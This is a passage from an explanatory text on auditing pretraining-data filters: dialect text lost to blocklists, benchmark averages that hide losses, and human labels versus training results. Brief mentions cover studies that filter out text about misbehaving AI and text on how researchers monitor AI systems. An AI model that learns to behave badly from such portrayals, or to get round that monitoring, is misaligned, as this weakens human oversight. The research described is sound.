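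The way a rule works usually suggests which groups to check. For a blocklist, these are people who use the listed words harmlessly, such as nurses, sex educators and speakers who have reclaimed a slur. For a minimum length, they are writers of captions, poems or product descriptions. A rule that requires common English words may discard pages that mix English with another language. It also makes sense to check any group the finished model is supposed to serve.

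The auditor should write down the list of groups before looking at the results. Even if the rules treated 22 groups identically, testing each for a difference at the usual 5% level would flag about one by chance. Testing a few broad groups chosen in advance, plus a random sample of everything else, will produce fewer false alarms. The random sample can also reveal groups that unexpectedly fare badly, like the organisations in *AboutMe*.

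An auditor can find a group's pages without determining any author's identity. The auditor can collect candidate pages using a simple signal, such as a dialect tool, a self-description or a list of terms, and then sample them for review by annotators who know the group well. For each sampled page, the annotators judge whether the text belongs to the group, using only what is on the page, and whether it is good under the rule's written purpose.

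Suppose a tool labels 10,000 pages as written in a dialect, and the rules keep 6,000 and discard 4,000. Speakers of the dialect read 200 random pages from each set.

- In the kept sample, 90 pages are in the dialect and good, which scales up to 2,700.
- In the discarded sample, 40 pages are in the dialect and good, which scales up to 800.
- The false-rejection rate is 800 / (2,700 + 800), or 22.9%.

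Pages that the tool picked by mistake no longer affect the result, but they waste labels. The margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points, so these 400 labels wouldn't be enough to show that the dialect has a higher loss rate than the pool in the running example, where the rate is 18.2%. The estimate also covers only pages that the tool found. If the tool mainly recognises slang, it will miss writing in the dialect that uses less slang. The blocklist is probably less likely to reject that writing, so the estimated loss will be too high.

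### When people want the text removed

Some good-looking pages that mention a group, or seem to come from one, are pages its members wouldn't want in the training data. The three speakers recruited by Deas and colleagues found features of African American English in some C4 texts, but thought that 51% of those texts were probably not by a native speaker. Most of that 51% didn't seem to be written by humans, and others were by companies imitating the dialect on social media. The speakers also rated whether texts reinforced stereotypes and whether a language model ought to produce similar text. The version of C4 made without the blocklist did worse on both measures, so the blocklist had removed some text that these speakers would also have rejected.

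That evidence is limited because the speakers hardly agreed. Kappa was 0.19 for whether a text was appropriate and about zero for whether it was stereotyping. Stranisci and colleagues found similar disagreement over sex work. Their annotators wanted 41 sentences removed for treating sex workers as commodities and 22 kept so that sex workers would remain visible, yet some advertisements in one group were very similar to advertisements in the other. Developers have to decide whether text of this kind belongs in the corpus and state this in the rule's written purpose, and they should ask the people concerned before they write it.

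Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would prefer that nobody trained a model on their writing, because of copyright or because they never gave consent. An annotator can't tell this from the page, so a developer who restores a discarded page because it is well written may be acting against its author's wishes. Developers should handle requests to be excluded separately from the curation rules, since a rule that discards a page for having 48 words does so whether or not its author wanted it excluded.

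Where a group does want some text removed, the auditor should report both how much of it the rules removed and how many good pages they discarded. In the example at the start of this section, the rules discard 90% of the bad pages in dialects A and B but only 10% of those in dialect C. Speakers of C lose more of their good writing and are left with more of the abuse. A blocklist could easily produce this combination by rejecting harmless uses of a listed word and missing insults that are spelled differently. Deas and colleagues found texts in the filtered version of C4 that speakers considered inappropriate. The blocklist had missed these texts because the swear words were misspelled or partly replaced by asterisks.

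## How average benchmark scores hide what was lost

Developers could easily miss the loss to speakers of dialect C, because they seldom judge a rule by what it discards. They usually judge it with an ablation run, in which they train otherwise identical models on data with and without the rule and compare their aggregate scores on the same benchmarks. An aggregate score is the average over many questions or tasks. If it is higher with the rule, the developers keep the rule.

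Ablation runs are useful because they measure something developers care about and don't require anyone to agree on what a good page is. But a rule can raise the average benchmark score while discarding most of the good text of a particular kind, and the usual ways of running the comparison make this hard to see.

### How FineWeb chose its rules

*The FineWeb Datasets* describes how a team at Hugging Face built a 15-trillion-token web corpus in 2024 and tested nearly every choice with ablation runs. To test a filter, the team trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on each version of the data, using different random samples of about 28 billion tokens and different starting values. It then averaged the models' scores on eight multiple-choice tests of common sense and school-level knowledge.

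The team first tried C4's rules. Deleting lines without closing punctuation gave the biggest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. C4's other rules together did better than the punctuation rule and removed only about 7%, so the team adopted those and looked for a replacement for the punctuation rule that would remove fewer tokens.

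The team computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of one old crawl, and looked for values that were much more common in the worse one. This produced 16 candidate rules, which they tested in ablation runs. They kept the three that raised the average benchmark score most.

| A document fails if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| at most 12% of its lines end with punctuation | 10.14% |
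| at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% |
| at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% |

Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average by about 1%. The new punctuation rule clearly improved on C4's, but the runs don't show how much of the 10% it removed was worth keeping. Song lyrics and lists of ingredients often have short lines without full stops, and a model could get worse at both without scoring lower on the eight tests.

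The team also kept C4's curly-bracket rule, which removed 2.8% of tokens and gave a small gain on HellaSwag. The rule may have discarded many programming tutorials. Of the eight tests, only MMLU covers programming, and only in a small part of its questions, so losing those tutorials would barely change the average.

### Dilution in the average

Even if the tests do cover the lost material, a few questions barely affect an average. If a group of questions makes up a share w of the total, then

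change in average = w × (change for the group) + (1 − w) × (change for the rest)

Suppose a rule discards most pages in a dialect, and 2% of the test questions depend on understanding that dialect. The model's score falls by 20 points on those questions and rises by 1 point on the rest. The average still rises by 0.58 points (0.02 × (−20) + 0.98 × 1). It would fall only if the score on the dialect questions dropped by more than 49 points.

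A team that looked at the group separately would probably notice a 20-point fall but could easily miss a five-point one. In a suite of 8,000 questions, the group would have 160, so the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores would be about 11 points.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered C4 with a quality classifier at four levels of strictness, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, and tested the models on question-answering tasks from seven domains. The table shows how scores changed compared with a model trained on unfiltered C4.

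| Text kept | Wikipedia | Books | Biomedical | Common sense | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +1.2 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
| 84% | −1.2 | −4.0 | +3.7 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| 73% | −0.3 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| 46% | −1.2 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 |

At every level, the average rose while the score on books fell. When the team instead removed the text that the classifier rated highest, the score on books rose by 2.1. These results are direct evidence that an average can hide a loss. The cause of the loss is less clear, because the classifier generally rates books highly. The results also concern a classifier, and hand-written rules may behave differently.

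Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 for toxicity. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. Models trained without the least toxic pages were the best at recognising it. This loss matters to anyone building a moderation tool, and a team that tested only question answering would not have measured it. The team would have had some warning, though, because the question-answering average also fell under most of the toxicity filters, by 2.7 for the strictest. Even a filter that discarded only toxic pages could cause this loss, since a model needs examples of abuse to learn to recognise it, so the result doesn't show that the filter made mistakes.

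Large enough losses do lower the average score. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first as a classifier discarded more text, then fell as it discarded even more.

### Tests that resemble the kept text

Many benchmarks consist of questions that people wrote from textbooks and encyclopedias, so a filter that favours such writing tends to raise scores on them. For example, a classifier selected the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb's 15 trillion for their educational value. Training models on this subset raised their scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science.

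*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched several corpora for long word sequences that also appear in 12 common tests. Nine tests had almost no overlap with any corpus. The other three, including MMLU, overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu. The shared text was in the passages, not the answers, so the models weren't simply memorising answers. Those three tests still favour the kind of writing FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept.

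The FineWeb team also measured how well its models predicted text from many sources. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu generally did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. The model trained on the full corpus did better on ordinary web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. The educational filter therefore raised the average benchmark score but made the model worse at predicting a dialect. A developer who wants a science tutor might accept that loss, but the average doesn't show it.

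*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in more detail. It examines filters that use a classifier trained to tell a small set of admired text from ordinary web text, and that keep the highest-scoring web pages. Developers generally assume that this filtering helps because the kept pages resemble the admired text. If so, a model trained on those pages should get better at predicting the admired text.

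The team trained 350-million-parameter models with increasingly strict filters. Scores on the easier part of ARC generally rose, but for most of the admired sets, the models' predictions of the admired text improved at first and then got worse. For two of them, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the admired text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

To find out why, the team split one admired set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, predictions improved steadily for the highest-scoring tenth and became much worse for the lowest. The classifier favours kinds of page that are common in the admired set and rare on the web, so admired text that reads like an ordinary web page gets a low score, and the filter discards web pages like it.

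Scores hid a loss here too, rising while the models got worse at predicting part of the text that the developers had chosen as their standard. Nait Saada and colleagues consider this loss beneficial because the parts of the standard that resemble web text are probably of lower quality. They may be right, but part of their evidence is that the high-scoring tenths are more similar to the ARC questions. That similarity doesn't show whether the lowest tenth is poorly written or just unlike exam questions.

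Benchmark scores can also hide what is lost when image data is filtered. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that keeping only images with English text raised scores on Western-centric tests but made models perform worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

### Rules chosen on the same tests

Testing many rules and keeping the best makes the winners look better than they are. If 16 rules have no effect, and chance gives each measured change a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of them will appear to raise the average score by about 0.5 points. FineWeb's gain was probably not just luck, since the team confirmed the benefit of its filtering steps with longer runs of 350 billion tokens. But those runs used the same tests, so they could confirm a benefit only on those tests.

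*FLUX* went further in fitting its data to its tests. One of its two quality classifiers learned to give higher scores to web pages that resemble practice questions from nine benchmarks. The team then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair with the highest average on the same nine benchmarks. It also used those benchmarks to compare its corpus with others. The team removed the 243 documents it found that overlapped with test questions, which protects against memorised answers, but the final score doesn't measure how the model does on anything the nine benchmarks leave out.

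As with labelled pages, the remedy is for a team to choose its rules using one group of tests and report results on another that it hasn't looked at. The second group should cover different abilities, because eight more exam-style tests would have mostly the same gaps.

### Equal token budgets

In most ablation runs, every model trains on the same number of tokens, so more text of the kind a rule keeps replaces whatever the rule discards. If 3% of a pool is poetry and a rule discards all of it, a model with a budget of 28 billion tokens gets 0.84 billion tokens of other text instead. The comparison shows whether the discarded text would have helped test scores more than its replacement did, but not whether it was worth keeping in addition to the other text.

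In *FLUX*, address and language filters alone left 42.4 billion tokens after deduplication. Adding document-level rules, including the Gopher rules and C4's blocklist, cut this by 44.8% to 23.4 billion, and the average score on nine tests rose from 41.76 to 44.24. But each model trained on only 10.6 billion tokens, less than half of even the smaller set, so the added rules could not leave a model short of text.

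This result is consistent with a hidden loss but doesn't prove one, because the missing 19 billion tokens may have been almost all junk. Two later versions of the pipeline are more informative. The first added line-level cleaning and kept 21.0 billion tokens, with an average score of 44.68. The second dropped the blocklist, added six more tests for deleting lines, and kept 27.2 billion tokens, with an average score of 45.45. Extra tests for deleting lines can hardly increase the amount of text, so the additional 6.2 billion tokens almost certainly came from dropping the blocklist. That text evidently did little harm to the average score and may even have raised it, though the cleaner lines could also explain the gain.

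Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. It was meant to remove most discussion of AI and nearly all negative portrayals of it, and they accepted that it would remove much else. It flagged any document containing a term such as "transformer", or a word like "robot" together with one like "dangerous" or "goals". It would probably flag a page about electrical transformers or a school robotics club's page about its goals. The team deliberately replaced the flagged documents with random repeats of the remaining ones, so the filtered and unfiltered models both trained on 500 billion tokens, but the filtered model saw only 453.5 billion different ones.

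After further training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. The two scored the same on MMLU and on school mathematics. They differed most on CUTE, which tests how well models handle the letters within words. The filtered model scored 28% and the unfiltered one 33%. The average seems to hide a loss here, but the difference may be due to chance, because the team trained only one model of each kind. Another of the team's models, trained on unfiltered data with about 1% of synthetic text about misbehaving AI, scored 26% on CUTE.

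These results are therefore consistent with a hidden loss, but they don't show that there was one. The obvious places to look would be robotics, software and computing, which the seven tests hardly cover. MMLU has questions on machine learning, but that is only one of its 57 subjects. If each subject counted equally, a 20-point fall in machine learning would lower the MMLU score by 0.35 points and the seven-test average by 0.05. Tice and colleagues were studying how text about AI affects models' behaviour, and they say that such a crude rule is probably unsuitable for production.

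*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* avoids the refilling problem by holding the pool constant instead of the token budget. It applies five filters to the same 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and trains models on each version for as long as they keep improving, repeating the text where necessary. If a filter discards 87% of the pool, its models can train only on the remaining 13%.

The filtered versions did better when models were small or training was short. Once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the unfiltered pool beat all five filters at predicting three other collections of text. A short ablation with a small model would have missed this reversal. The result doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now, because the paper projects that the whole of Common Crawl would overtake one standard set of filters only at around 10³⁰ computing operations,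 about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest recent training runs.

### Noise in small runs

Teams test rules on small models because large ones cost too much, but small models' scores vary from run to run even on the same data. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web pages, trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two corpora, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the average score was about 0.39 points for one corpus and 0.36 for the other. With this much noise, a team that trained one model with a rule and one without would see a higher average with the rule about one time in six, even if the rule actually lowered the average by half a point.

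*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports similar variation, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49 points after 21 billion tokens. Adding synthetic text raised scores by about five points, well above that variation, but the effect of a single curation rule is usually much smaller.

Scores on individual tests can vary more than the average. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds, had very different accuracies on many tests, even when they read the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. One run's score on one test, whether it falls or stays the same, is therefore weak evidence of whether anything was lost.

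One common response is to use only stable tests. The FineWeb team chose tests whose scores varied little between runs, rose steadily during training and were better than guessing. This makes small changes in the average easier to detect, but it excludes tests of any ability that small models don't have yet. *DataDecide* (2025) reports that programming tasks are too hard for small models' accuracy to show which training data is better. Measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer solved this problem for programming but not for two mathematics tests. A rule that deletes most programming tutorials could therefore pass a small ablation even if it included a programming test scored by accuracy.

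### Checks that reveal the loss

The easiest check is to publish the scores for each test and group alongside the average. The loss on books that Longpre and colleagues found is visible only because they published separate scores. Removal rates can suggest which groups to include. Each group also needs enough questions. Increasing the number from 160 to 800 reduces the margin of error on the difference between two models from about 11 points to about 5. Repeating the runs with several seeds shows whether a difference is larger than the usual variation between runs.

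Many kinds of text have no benchmark, so the auditor can measure loss on rejected pages instead. Loss is the average of −log(p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it, so a lower loss means better predictions. The auditor sets aside a random sample of the discards before training, makes sure no copies remain in the training data, and compares the loss on this sample of models trained with and without the rule.

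The sample has to be labelled because a model trained without the rule will usually also be better at predicting menus and error messages, and being worse at those doesn't matter. Suppose that on the good pages the blocklist discards, the loss is 3.1 for the model trained with the blocklist and 2.9 for the one trained without it. The model trained with the blocklist then gives the correct token a probability about 18% lower, on a geometric average. If the two models have nearly the same loss on good kept pages, the blocklist has made the model worse at one kind of good text. Calculating the loss separately for each rule and group shows which kind.

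This check takes little extra work once the ablation models exist. The FineWeb team used about 80,000 processor hours to train more than 70 models and released all of them. Anyone with a few hundred labelled pages from FineWeb's discards could use these models to find out which good pages its rules made harder to predict.

A check that takes more compute is to train a model on the rejected text. The FineWeb team did this when removing duplicates across all its crawls barely improved the average score. This step had removed about 90% of a crawl from 2013. The team trained one model on the 31 billion tokens left in that crawl and another on 171 billion tokens from the text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The team then read samples and found more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords in the text it had kept, so it changed its method to remove duplicates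 only within each crawl. The corpus hadn't lost all of the removed text, because copies of much of it survived in newer crawls, but the experiment revealed a fault that couldn't be identified from the average score.

To test a curation rule, the auditor can restore the pages that only that rule rejected and train a model on the enlarged set. A second model should train on the kept set alone for the same number of steps, repeating text if necessary. Comparing the two models shows whether the restored pages help the model more than another pass over the kept ones. Su and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind when they trained models with highly rated text exempted from the filters.

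The answer can change with scale, so it is better to run this comparison at more than one model size. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a one-billion-parameter model did better on unfiltered text than on filtered text after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes over a pool of ten billion. The auditor also needs scores for each group, because restoring a few thousand pages in a dialect may greatly improve the model's grasp of that dialect and leave the average unchanged.

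## When human judgement and training results conflict

Developers write curation rules to get a better model, but people may be poor judges of which pages will improve it. If so, human labels are the wrong standard for the rules. An audit based on them would count a discarded page that annotators like as a false rejection even if training on it would not have improved the model, and a rule that scored well might still keep the wrong pages.

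### Human labels in the DCLM study

The best-known evidence for this objection comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors volunteered to judge whether 499 random web documents were good or bad for training a language model. Each document received labels from three of them, and the majority vote became the gold label. The annotators agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

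The team then compared these labels with the scores that several quality filters gave the documents. It measured the match by ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter scores a random good document above a random bad one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect match 100%. For each filter, the team also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on roughly the top 15% of documents. It scored the models on CORE, an average of 22 tests on which guessing earns 0% and perfect answers earn 100%.

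Most of the filters used fastText, software for building simple classifiers based on words and short phrases. The best and worst of these, judged by the models trained on the data they selected, both matched the human labels at about 73%. A filter called AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a page is suitable for training, matched them at about 82%. But the model trained on its selections scored about 28.5% on CORE, while several fastText filters led to scores above 31%.

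The team also looked for a pattern on individual tests. Filters that matched human judgement more closely seemed to do slightly better on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and worse on SQuAD, where the answers are found in a passage. On both tests, agreement with human judgement explained less than 30% of the variation in scores. Most other tests showed no relationship.

Another of the team's results suggests that intuition is a poor guide. The best fastText filter was trained on a collection of instructions with answers and on popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the text it selected scored 41.0% on CORE, compared with 35.7% when the filter was trained on Wikipedia, which most people would probably have picked as an example of good text.

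### What the study tested

These results are good evidence against choosing a quality filter only by how well it matches human judgement. They are weaker evidence against human labels in general, partly because the study tested only one definition of a good document. The annotators and AskLLM received very similar instructions to judge whether a document would help with tasks such as writing letters, poems and emails, and whether it was free of harmful content. This may be why AskLLM matched the annotators so well. Labels based on a different definition might have predicted training results better.

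The labels were also yes-or-no, so they couldn't rank the good documents. If half of the pool was good, a filter that kept only 15% of documents would discard 70% of the good ones, even if it matched the annotators perfectly. The labels couldn't show which good ones to keep. ROC-AUC has a related weakness because it counts pairs of documents at every score, including pairs far below the cutoff, so two filters with the same ROC-AUC can keep very different text.

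Li, Fang and colleagues suspect that people choose text with too little variety. That seems plausible, because someone judging one recipe can't tell how many others the corpus already contains. But the team compared only a few filters at one model size, and acknowledges that it couldn't sufficiently explore variation between runs.

The study's biggest limitation for auditing is that it provides no evidence about false rejections, because all 499 documents had already passed the curation rules. The annotators' task was also harder than most of an auditor's work. One of their examples of a good document was a bland list of the pros and cons of buying travel guides. Deciding whether that list would help a model is much harder than recognising an error message or a page of gibberish, which many curation rules try to remove.

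*Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) found a similar mismatch when text was retrieved rather than used for training. Six human experts and four language models ranked four versions of a corpus in the same order, but a question-answering system was no more accurate when it retrieved passages from the versions they preferred. This also shows that people can agree about quality without predicting usefulness.

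Some developers still treat human labels as the standard for quality filters. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic language model, compares fastText classifiers by how well they match human labels on equal numbers of good and bad documents. If the DCLM result also holds for Arabic, the classifier that best matches the labels may not produce the best model.

### Beam's quality classifiers

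Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a case where quality judgements and training results mostly agreed. Beam is an open-weight model that Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company first tested two public classifiers, from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of documents, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, that it had picked to expose mistakes. The classifiers' ROC-AUCs were only 0.65 and 0.52, so Reflection built its own.

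Reflection made ablation runs its main test rather than assume that better agreement would lead to better training. Each classifier sorted the same English web text into quality tiers. Reflection then trained models of several sizes on the text, repeating the higher tiers more often. Three evaluations that took fewer resources supported these runs.

| Evaluation | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's fastText | Reflection's main classifier |
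|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a model judge on ordinary web pages (ROC-AUC) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Match with labels on the hand-picked documents (ROC-AUC) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Match with a model judge's ranking of about 100 documents (rank correlation) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Reflection reports that the training runs ranked the classifiers in the same order. The match can't be exact, because the three rankings differ on whether DCLM or FineWeb-Edu is better, but all three put Reflection's main classifier first and its fastText version second. A model trained on data chosen by DCLM's classifier would have needed about 1.35 times as much training compute to predict general web text as well as one trained on data chosen by Reflection's main classifier. Reflection concludes that the evaluations that take less compute can stand in for training runs.

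This is only indirect evidence for human judgement. Reflection trained both of its classifiers on labels from a language model, and the first row of the table uses labels from the same kind of judge, so its classifiers had an advantage there. The main human input was the hand-picked documents, on which the judge's final version reached a kappa of 0.82. Still, classifiers trained to imitate a judge that agreed with people produced better training data, the opposite of what happened with AskLLM. Four classifiers are too few to show when to expect the same result again.

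Reflection also tested the standard Gopher-style rules on the science, code and mathematics pages that its own pipeline had selected from the web. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group, or about 1.8 trillion in total. If all of that text was worth keeping, the rules' recall on it was between 12% and 20%. That assumption rests on Reflection's own selection, which relied on judge scores, classifiers and document inspection. Reflection's text extractor also preserves formulas and code that other extractors often drop, which may make pages more likely to fail tests for symbols and letters. Even so, the low recall is a strong reason to audit those rules on technical text.

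### When no filter was the best filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took the objection to human labels further by asking whether text that almost everyone would call junk might still help a large enough model.

When researchers compared a 670-million-token pool with five filtered versions of it, the unfiltered pool eventually gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters. The strictest version, made with DCLM's full pipeline, kept only 2.1% of the tokens. The researchers trained models of 15 million to one billion parameters and judged each version by the best result it could produce with any amount of compute. They measured results by how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic collection called Cosmopedia.

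For the smallest model, the unfiltered pool did worse than the four less strictly filtered versions and seemed unlikely to catch up. Two of the three test collections consist of filtered web text, so the larger models trained on raw pages became better at predicting filtered text than those trained on filtered pages. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

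The DCLM version had only about 14 million tokens, which might have been too few for a fair test, so Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. The unfiltered pool still gave better results.

To estimate what would happen with all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's Common Crawl pool, they repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on pools of up to ten billion tokens and models of up to seven billion parameters. They measured how much compute models trained on the unfiltered pool needed to overtake those trained on the filtered one. They then extrapolated the trend, assuming either that models train on 600 tokens per parameter or that they make four passes over the pool. Under both assumptions, the estimate for the full pool was about 10³⁰ operations.

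That is a very long extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times the largest one they tested. The two methods also imply very different models at 10³⁰ operations, with the first giving roughly 17 trillion parameters and about 40 passes over the pool, and the second roughly 170 trillion parameters. Beam has half a trillion parameters, only some of which are active for any token, and its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate. The projected crossover would take about 300,000 times as many operations.

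Simple filters still help when less computing is available. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model with 2.7 billion parameters. The version trained on rejected text did worst on German tests, and filtering with text patterns and word lists improved scores considerably. The rejected text could still contain many good pages, even if it was poor on average.

Evidence on whether larger models need looser filters is mixed. In Reflection's tests, the best share of English web text to keep grew from 15% at the smallest scale to 30% at the largest, and the company kept 45% for Beam, which is larger still. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in the best threshold once they allowed for noise.

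### What "bad" means for a rejected page

Mohri and colleagues also added deliberately useless text to their pool. Some documents were random strings of letters, and others were real web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds made small models worse. But a model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better with most of the collections of shuffled pages than without them. Their explanation is that a shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

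No annotator would call a shuffled page good, but training on it can help one model and harm another, depending on the model's size and how long it trains. If pages are labeled by training results, the same page can therefore need different labels for different training runs.

In the extreme case, this standard also makes recall meaningless. Suppose that a large enough model benefits from all 1,000,000 documents in the running example. Every discarded document is then a false rejection, and the rules' recall is 20% because they kept 200,000 documents. Discarding 80% of the pool at random would give the same recall, so the measure could no longer distinguish careful rules from careless ones.

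The experiment doesn't require so strong a conclusion, because it compared whole collections, and a collection can be useful even if some of its pages do harm. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements that look like ordinary facts to be harmful, for example many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. In a small check of pages related to four exam subjects, a language model found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answers as contradicting them. That is reassuring for those subjects, but not for every topic on the web.

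Predictability isn't a reliable substitute for human judgement or training results. Language models found the removed Portuguese pages hard to predict, which Vinagre and colleagues took as a sign of low quality. But shuffled pages are also hard to predict, and they still helped a large model. One of the four models in the Portuguese test had also trained on the finished corpus, which may have made the kept pages easier for it to predict.

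An audit that calls a page bad should therefore state the standard it used. When an annotator marks a page as bad, they mean that it doesn't meet the rule's written purpose. A poor training result means that a group of pages was less useful than the alternative for one model trained with one budget.

### What training results leave out

A training run can't show whether a rule does what its author intended. Suppose a rule meant to catch spam mostly removes poetry. The model's scores may rise slightly because the tests contain no poems, and the developer will conclude that the spam rule works. Someone who reads 50 of the rejected pages will notice the mistake. Average scores can also hide whose writing a rule removes, as the loss of dialect writing showed.

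Ordinary scores also don't show whether a rule removes harmful text. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* measured prediction and question answering, not whether the models learned to write abuse or repeat someone's address. A person whose medical details are on a web page has good reason to want the page removed from the training data, even if it would improve the model. Reflection removes pornography and personal data as a safety measure separate from its quality filters.

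Some filters are meant to make a model worse at something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) discusses removing text about dangerous capabilities, or about the methods researchers use to test and monitor AI systems. If the model knew less about those subjects as a result, the filter would have worked.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of evidence for a filter of this sort, meant to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A blocklist flagged documents with at least two listed terms. In one version, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled documents then decided which flagged documents to remove. Training results showed that the filtering worked. The models knew little of the target material, and up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text didn't fully restore the missing knowledge.

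Those results didn't show how much harmless text the blocklist had removed. In the final phase of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the version with the classifier removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore classified about 47% of the documents that the blocklist rejected as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities with either version, so general scores alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect such a high false-omission rate.

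The argument that large models don't need filtering doesn't apply to filters that remove a subject from the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford, on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which this kind of filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. It also describes biological models whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Whether a genome belongs to such a virus is a question for a biologist, and the model's test scores have no bearing on it.

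### Matching the standard to the purpose

Which standard to use depends on the purpose that the developers wrote down for the rule.

| Purpose of the rule | Main standard | What other evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove error messages, gibberish or placeholder text | Human labels | Training runs show whether removing it helps the model |
| Remove abuse, pornography or personal data | Human labels under a written policy | Tests of the model show whether it still produces such text |
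| Remove unintelligible text without losing dialects | Labels from people who know the dialects | Loss on labelled pages shows what the model failed to learn |
| Raise scores on particular abilities | Training runs | Human labels suggest what to test and help explain the results |
| Keep a model from learning a dangerous subject | Tests of what the model knows | Expert labels show how much harmless text was lost |

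Many rules have more than one purpose. A minimum page length, for example, may be meant both to remove empty pages and to raise benchmark scores. If annotators find that it rejects many useful short pages, but restoring them doesn't improve the model, the rule has failed at the first purpose but may have succeeded at the second. The developers then have to decide which purpose matters more.

Test scores are also only a proxy for what developers want. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* suggests that very strict filtering hurts models because it optimizes too hard for a proxy for quality. A team can make the same mistake by adjusting its rules until the average on a few benchmarks stops rising, or until the annotators stop complaining.

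Human descriptions can still help find text that trains models well. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) looked for useful documents in web text with low quality ratings. It grouped documents by properties such as educational level, depth of reasoning and timeliness, trained small models on each group with two random seeds, and then combined the most promising properties. Timeliness was the strongest single signal. Training results determined which groups were useful, but the groups to test came from properties that people can understand.

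An auditor can also test directly whether human labels predict training value for a particular rule. A few hundred labelled pages are too little text for a training run, so the auditor uses a classifier trained on human labels to sort the pages that only this rule rejects into probably good and probably bad. The auditor then adds the same number of tokens from each group to separate copies of the kept set and trains several models on each copy. If the probably good pages help more, the labels are a useful guide to which of the rule's rejects to restore. If they don't, the labels can still show whether the rule does what its author intended, but the developer shouldn't expect restoring those pages to improve the model.
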